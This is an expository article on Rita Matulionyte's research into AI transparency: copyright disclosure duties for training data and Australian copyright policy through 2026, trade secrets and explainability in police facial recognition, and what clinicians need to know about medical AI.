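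Publishing the whole dataset lets owners search for their works, but it may expose personal information or trade secrets, and the dataset often doesn't record who owns each work. A summary avoids much of this but may be useless to an individual author. If a company discloses only that it used 11,000 books from one website, a novelist doesn't know whether hers was among them. Certification, where an independent body checks the data in confidence, might work for small datasets, but it's close to impossible for the roughly five billion image and text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion, many of which would raise the orphan works problem again. The certifier would also have to decide which country's copyright law to check against.

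She therefore proposes a general duty to provide effective transparency, with developers choosing the method from an industry code. Whoever compiles a dataset would record the sources and known owners, whoever trains a model would record which data went into it, and the company selling the model would pass this information on. Owners could complain if it was inadequate. In return, a developer who made its best reasonable efforts to clear rights and disclose data would not have to pay damages for the works it missed, though it might have to remove them or pay a licence fee.

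Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman make a more basic objection to disclosure duties. They argue that if training is fair use, owners have no right to enforce and so no legitimate claim to the information. Matulionyte agrees that this would follow, but doesn't accept that training is always fair use. She points to two American judgments of 2025, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, which found fair use on their facts but indicated that it wouldn't cover every case. She also says lawmakers should settle which uses need permission before they impose disclosure duties. This makes her proposal coherent, but it would be slow to adopt because it depends on a new licensing system and a new liability rule whose details she leaves for later research. The code would also need the agreement of developers and copyright owners, who in Australia have agreed on very little.

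### Australian law at the end of 2026

The Productivity Commission dropped the idea of an exception and recommended in its final report that the government monitor the licensing market instead, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Watchdog backs copyright licensing for Australian AI*. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese again rejected free use. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) quotes him as insisting on "the artist's control" over training. In *No free pass for AI*, Hamilton Locke listed statutory, collective and voluntary licensing as the main models under consideration and expected draft legislation in early 2027.

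The government's position looked less firm by September, when Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that the government was considering whether to allow training on local content. Matulionyte wrote about the planned legislation for the Kluwer blog on 24 September. In an October letter to Albanese, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other industry groups described reported proposals to protect AI developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals with owners. The groups called this a TDM exception in all but name. They also objected to extended collective licensing, because owners would have to opt out to keep control. Such a fund would pay owners but remove their power to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's July promise.

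Opposition continued in November. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reported that a former head of Australia's competition regulator had warned of a constitutional challenge and called for negotiated licences or court intervention. The government gained some support on 24 November, when Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that a parliamentary inquiry had backed finding a new way to pay artists. The music industry still opposed any change.

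The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) noted on 2 November that the government had released no legislative text. For now, the Copyright Act of 1968 applies, with no exception for text and data mining and no special licence for AI. A developer who copies protected works in Australia for training generally needs the owners' permission, but companies train most large models overseas.

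## Facial recognition, medical AI and the limits of secrecy

Suppose police stop a woman in the street because facial recognition technology (FRT), software that processes images of faces, has matched her to a picture of a wanted person. She may want to know whether the police used FRT and how often it makes mistakes. These are questions of transparency, which means disclosing whether, where and how someone uses an AI system, and how its developer built and tested it. She may also want to know why the system matched her. That question is closer to explainability, which concerns the reasons for a system's output.

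*Transparency of Facial Recognition Technology and Trade Secrets* (Matulionyte, 2024) limits explainability to technical accounts of how a model works or how it produced a particular output. If the police tell the woman that the wanted person has similar features and the same name, she has an explanation in the everyday sense. Matulionyte discusses such explanations under transparency, presumably because giving one doesn't require analysing the model.

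Her background in intellectual property led her to ask what happens when information about how a system works belongs to someone else. Police often buy FRT from a company, which can refuse to reveal how it works by claiming a trade secret. Matulionyte raised the problem during the World Intellectual Property Organization's talks on new technologies. Her example was COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. One defendant asked for its parameters so he could challenge the decision about him, but the court refused because of trade secret protection. She said this arguably violated due process, and added that trade secrets can also hide training data from copyright owners.

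### The Lithuanian project

Much of Matulionyte's evidence on facial recognition comes from the project she led in Lithuania from 1 June 2021 to 31 May 2023. Its budget was about 150,000 euros, according to the Law Institute of the Lithuanian Centre for Social Sciences' *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies*. She worked with Monika Zalnieriute of the University of New South Wales and two researchers in Vilnius, Agnė Limantė and Eglė Kavoliūnaitė-Ragauskienė, to identify the legal risks of facial recognition in the Lithuanian public sector and propose solutions.

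The team compared legislation, reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and studied how Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia had used FRT. They wanted to learn from countries that use it widely as well as from those that restrict it.

For her work on transparency, Matulionyte drew on 32 online interviews, held from October 2021 to March 2022, with police officers, government representatives, staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and IT and legal experts from Europe, the United States and the Asia-Pacific. None of these groups consisted of people whom police had stopped after a facial recognition match, so her account of what such people want to know relies mostly on professionals' opinions.

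The project held an online conference on 15 September 2022, with 22 presentations by 26 speakers. In 2023 it produced recommendations in Lithuanian, *Veido atpažinimo technologijų naudojimas teisėsaugos srityje*, by Matulionytė, Limantė and Kavoliūnaitė-Ragauskienė. The recommendations summarise the main legal risks of police use of FRT and propose improvements to policy and law. In a separate study, Kavoliūnaitė-Ragauskienė found that Lithuania had no specific rules on FRT and little public debate about it. She also took part in the Lithuanian justice ministry's consultations on video surveillance and biometric data in April 2022.

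### Which information is really secret

In *Reconciling trade secrets and explainable AI* (2022), an article for the *European Intellectual Property Review*, Matulionyte asked when trade secrets conflict with explainability and how to resolve the conflict, using FRT as a case study. Her detailed answer, in her 2024 chapter, is mostly about transparency. She had concluded that explanations in her narrow sense hardly threaten trade secrets. An explanation shown to a system's users isn't secret, and it reveals little else of value.

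Trade secrets in an FRT system could include the source code, the algorithm's parameters, the training data and the results of tests. They normally don't include the fact that a police force uses FRT, or where and why it does so, because that information has no commercial value of its own. The force may have security reasons for silence, but it can't rely on the developer's trade secrets. Matulionyte therefore starts from what each group needs:

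| Who wants the information | What they need | Do trade secrets prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| People whose faces the system scans | Where, when and why police use it, its accuracy, the legal safeguards and how to complain | No |
| Officers who use it | How it works in general, its accuracy in different settings and its limitations | No |
| Certifiers and auditors | Parameters, training data, testing methods and results | Usually not, because they have to keep what they see confidential |
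| Court experts | Much the same technical information | Usually not, because courts can restrict who sees it |
| Police authorities buying a system | Certification and trial results, or technical data if they have the expertise | Sometimes |
| NGOs and researchers | Anything from the purpose and results of police use to the algorithm and its data | Often, if they want technical data |

Accuracy is a harder case than it appears in the table. Matulionyte treats accuracy rates as generally public, but she also lists the results of real-life tests among the things a developer could protect. The woman can't learn much from a headline accuracy figure about how the system performs at night in a crowded street, and the developer may regard that information as secret.

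COMPAS doesn't fit Matulionyte's scheme very well either. She now mentions the case as a common example of the problem and argues that the reality is more nuanced. Under her scheme, an expert could have examined the software in confidence for the defendant. But the court refused the defendant access, so the scheme depends on judges being willing to allow such an examination.

Regulators may also have trouble getting information from companies. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information without preventing effective enforcement. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), authorities can demand disclosure only where it is "strictly necessary", a standard the Act doesn't define, and a company can often obstruct them just by asserting confidentiality. If this is right, Matulionyte is too optimistic about how easily confidentiality rules can solve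 the problem.

She is less optimistic about police buyers and NGOs. A police authority can negotiate a contractual right to information, but it may lack legal advice or bargaining power, or may not foresee what information it will need years later. Some government bodies have had trouble getting information about AI tools after buying them. NGOs can make freedom of information requests, but the legislation generally exempts trade secrets.

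In common law countries such as Australia and the UK, trade secret law has a public interest defence, under which someone who discloses a secret can escape liability by proving that the disclosure was in the public interest. Matulionyte finds the defence of little use here because it protects people who already have the information and gives nobody a right to ask for it. The person most likely to benefit is an employee of the developer who reveals that the company lied about its technology's accuracy.

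Even the employee might lose. Australian courts limit the defence to matters such as national security, fraud and breaches of the law, and it's unclear whether a biased system is serious enough. The court might accept disclosure to a government authority but not to an NGO. The employee might also be unable to show that the system is faulty until independent experts have examined the information at issue.

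One response would be to add a broader public interest exception to the law. Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, argue that such exceptions would probably be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. Matulionyte narrows the conflict considerably but doesn't fully resolve it. She proposes no particular exception and ends the chapter by calling for more research on how to balance developers' interests against those of police authorities and NGOs.

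### Investment, evasion and misleading explanations

The main objection to disclosure is that developers will invest less if competitors can copy their work. Matulionyte's approach answers much of this objection, since most people don't need information that a competitor could use, and auditors and court experts can review it confidentially. Her approach is less convincing for NGOs, because they usually investigate a system to publish what they find.

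Some campaigners want more disclosure than Matulionyte does. Biometric Update reported in *Civil liberties network calls for radical transparency in police use* that a network of human rights organisations had called for disclosure of source code and training data. Matulionyte thinks the general public couldn't interpret these, but she accepts that NGOs with technical staff have a legitimate interest in them.

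Another objection is that disclosure helps people evade the system, since a wanted man who knows where the cameras are can take another street. In the 2024 chapter, Matulionyte treats this as a matter of government secrecy and leaves it aside. She still thinks the public should know where and when police use FRT, and points out that London's Metropolitan Police already publishes such information on its website. She is more worried about the effect on innocent people, who may stay away from a protest if they learn that police will scan faces there.

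She largely accepts the objection that explanations can mislead. The techniques that generate them have no quality guarantees, and she doubts that experts would give them much weight. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol, the EU's police agency, agree that no known method is guaranteed to reflect how a model works. But they still consider such methods the second most promising way to help people understand AI, after teaching them more about it.

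Some of Matulionyte's interviewees thought explanations were unnecessary when police use FRT to identify someone, because an officer can compare the two faces. That check is sensible but not a reliable safeguard. Bernot, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Typology of transparency as best practice*, list wrongful arrests and even wrongful convictions among the harms of FRT, and these can happen even when an officer is able to compare the faces.

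### A framework for police disclosure

In *Increasing transparency around facial recognition technologies in law enforcement* (Matulionyte, 2023), she turned from trade secrets to the wider question of how much police should disclose. She argued that the public lacks basic information about which government bodies use facial recognition, for what purposes and with what safeguards. Existing guidelines didn't specify how much transparency each use requires, so she proposed criteria for deciding.

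Facial recognition used for authentication compares one face with one stored picture, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification compares a face with a whole database, either live or from a recording. Categorisation sorts people by characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, or by their apparent emotions.

The framework covers both low-risk and high-risk uses, and riskier uses call for more disclosure. Authentication is usually less risky than identification, and live identification in public places is riskier than a search of old footage. A border gate that checks a traveller against her passport therefore calls for less disclosure than a camera that scans everyone in a square.

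Matulionyte examines organisational, technical, legal and operational obstacles and how to address them. For example, trade secrets are a legal obstacle, and the difficulty of explaining an output is a technical one.

Events in Australia suggest that organisational obstacles can hinder transparency more than trade secrets do. The Australian Federal Police tried Clearview AI, a search tool built on faces scraped from the internet, during a trial the company offered between October 2019 and March 2020. The privacy commissioner later found that the force had broken its obligations by not assessing the privacy risks first. In 2023, the *Guardian* revealed through freedom of information requests that staff had also tried two similar tools, PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID. They reportedly did so without the force's knowledge, which would have prevented it from disclosing the use regardless of trade secret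 law.

Matulionyte also worked on this problem outside policing, in the project that mapped automated tools in New South Wales agencies. People can hardly ask how a tool affected their case if they don't know the agency has one. She cites a November 2021 report by the New South Wales Ombudsman as evidence that governments disclose too little about their use of AI.

Bernot and colleagues interviewed 30 technology, policy and academic experts in Australia and found that companies and public bodies often misuse the idea of transparency to justify FRT. They distinguish between transparency about the technology, how it functions, the procedures around it, communication with the public and the context of its use. A police force could do well on one of these and badly on the rest. They also cite Zalnieriute's warning about "transparency washing", in which openness about procedure distracts from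 who holds power.

### The Cambridge handbook

*The Cambridge Handbook of Facial Recognition in the Modern State* grew out of the September 2022 conference. Its 19 chapters focus on government use of FRT, because governments have coercive powers that companies lack. The first part covers the technology and its history, then privacy, discrimination, protest and the war in Ukraine. The second covers the law in Europe, the Americas, the Asia-Pacific and Africa, and includes both democratic and authoritarian states.

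Matulionyte and Zalnieriute (2024) wrote in *Facial Recognition in the Modern State*, their introduction to the book, that no country yet had a comprehensive legal framework for state use of FRT. They called for new laws, rules and frameworks to prevent harm. Their contributors disagree about how strict these should be. In her own chapter, Zalnieriute argues for banning FRT in public spaces. Nessa Lynch and Liz Campbell, writing about Australia and New Zealand, would ban unacceptable uses and allow less hazardous ones.

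In her chapter on trade secrets, Matulionyte doesn't take a side on prohibition. She acknowledges that transparency and explainability alone wouldn't fix the essential problems with FRT. If Zalnieriute is right, police shouldn't use live FRT cameras even if they disclose everything about them.

### Shops and payments

In May 2022 Matulionyte wrote an article for *The Conversation* about concerns raised by Mastercard's system for paying "with a smile or a wave", and gave interviews to ABC Perth, Radio Adelaide and Lawson Media about FRT in shops.

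In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A payment system that customers choose to join is therefore much easier to justify than cameras that scan everyone who enters a shop. The AI Act's ban on live facial identification in public places applies to law enforcement, with exceptions, and doesn't cover shops.

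Australia has no special law on FRT. Researchers proposed a model law in 2022, but the government hasn't implemented it. Under the Privacy Act, organisations generally need consent to collect biometric information, but the consent can be implied. Bernot and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a minimal notice can make it lawful for a supermarket or stadium to collect people's facial data. In a survey they cite, only 3 per cent of Australians thought it fair for retailers to require biometric data from customers.

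### From police officers to doctors

Doctors, like police officers, face the question of how much they need to know about an AI system before they rely on it. In *Should AI-enabled Medical Devices be Explainable?* (2022), Matulionyte and her colleagues concluded that explainability has only a limited role in medicine. They found that most of the people concerned need more transparency about how developers build medical AI and check its quality.

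She continued this work with Tatiana Aranovich, a doctoral researcher at Macquarie who had spent eight years at Brazil's national health regulator. They had already written a chapter on trade secrets and explainability for the *Research Handbook on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 Aranovich wrote a report on transparency and explainability during an internship at the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices in Australia.

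For a pilot project, Aranovich and Matulionyte conducted semi-structured interviews with 12 health professionals in Australia and New Zealand about what information clinicians need and when. *Transparency fallacy* (2025), which they presented at a bioethics conference, reports the results. They published a longer article with Farah Magrabi in *Computer Law and Security Review* in December 2026.

Most participants wanted to know that a product contained AI, how it fitted into their clinical work and how to use it. They thought other details mattered more to regulators, researchers and the people who buy equipment. But clinicians often don't read labels, know little about AI and already have too much information to deal with. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The researchers use the term "medical AI transparency fallacy" for the belief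 that more information will ensure safe and ethical use.

Twelve interviews can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is. They also record what clinicians say about using AI, which may differ from what they do on a ward. *The Black Box and the Physician*, a study of AI systems for cancer and multiple sclerosis, found that medical professionals cared far more about training data and validation than about a system's internal logic. This is consistent with Matulionyte's view on explainability, but it suggests that some clinicians want information that her participants would leave to regulators.

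*Critical Engagement* makes a more positive case for transparency, arguing that it can help doctors engage critically with AI models and so improve their medical practice. This is compatible with the interviews, because potentially useful information may still not help doctors who never read it, and the practical question is how to get them to use it.

Aranovich proposed some answers for a 2026 seminar announced in the University of Copenhagen's *Beyond the Transparency Myth*. She argues that developers should design information to suit clinical work, and that medical education and professional guidance should help deliver it. She also wants regulators to require fuller disclosures so that outsiders can scrutinise the products. This resembles Matulionyte's approach to policing, in that users get a short, usable account and specialists get the technical detail.

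Matulionyte has become less enthusiastic about explainability. In October 2021, just as the interviews for the Lithuanian project were starting, she presented *A call for more explainable AI in law enforcement* with Ambreen Hanif (Matulionyte and Hanif, 2021). By 2024 she thought that few people involved with police FRT needed explanations. Part of the change is in how she defines the term. In her statement on COMPAS she had treated access to parameters and training data as part of getting an explanation, and she now classes it as transparency. But the medical studies also cast doubt on whether transparency itself does much good unless someone acts on the information.

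The titles of her projects have changed in the same direction. In 2023 she led "Towards Transparent and Explainable AI in Government Sector". Macquarie University lists her current grant for medical AI as "Transparent and Safe AI in Healthcare". Her fellow chief investigators on that grant are Magrabi and Amin Beheshti, and her former co-author Jyh-An Lee is a partner investigator.
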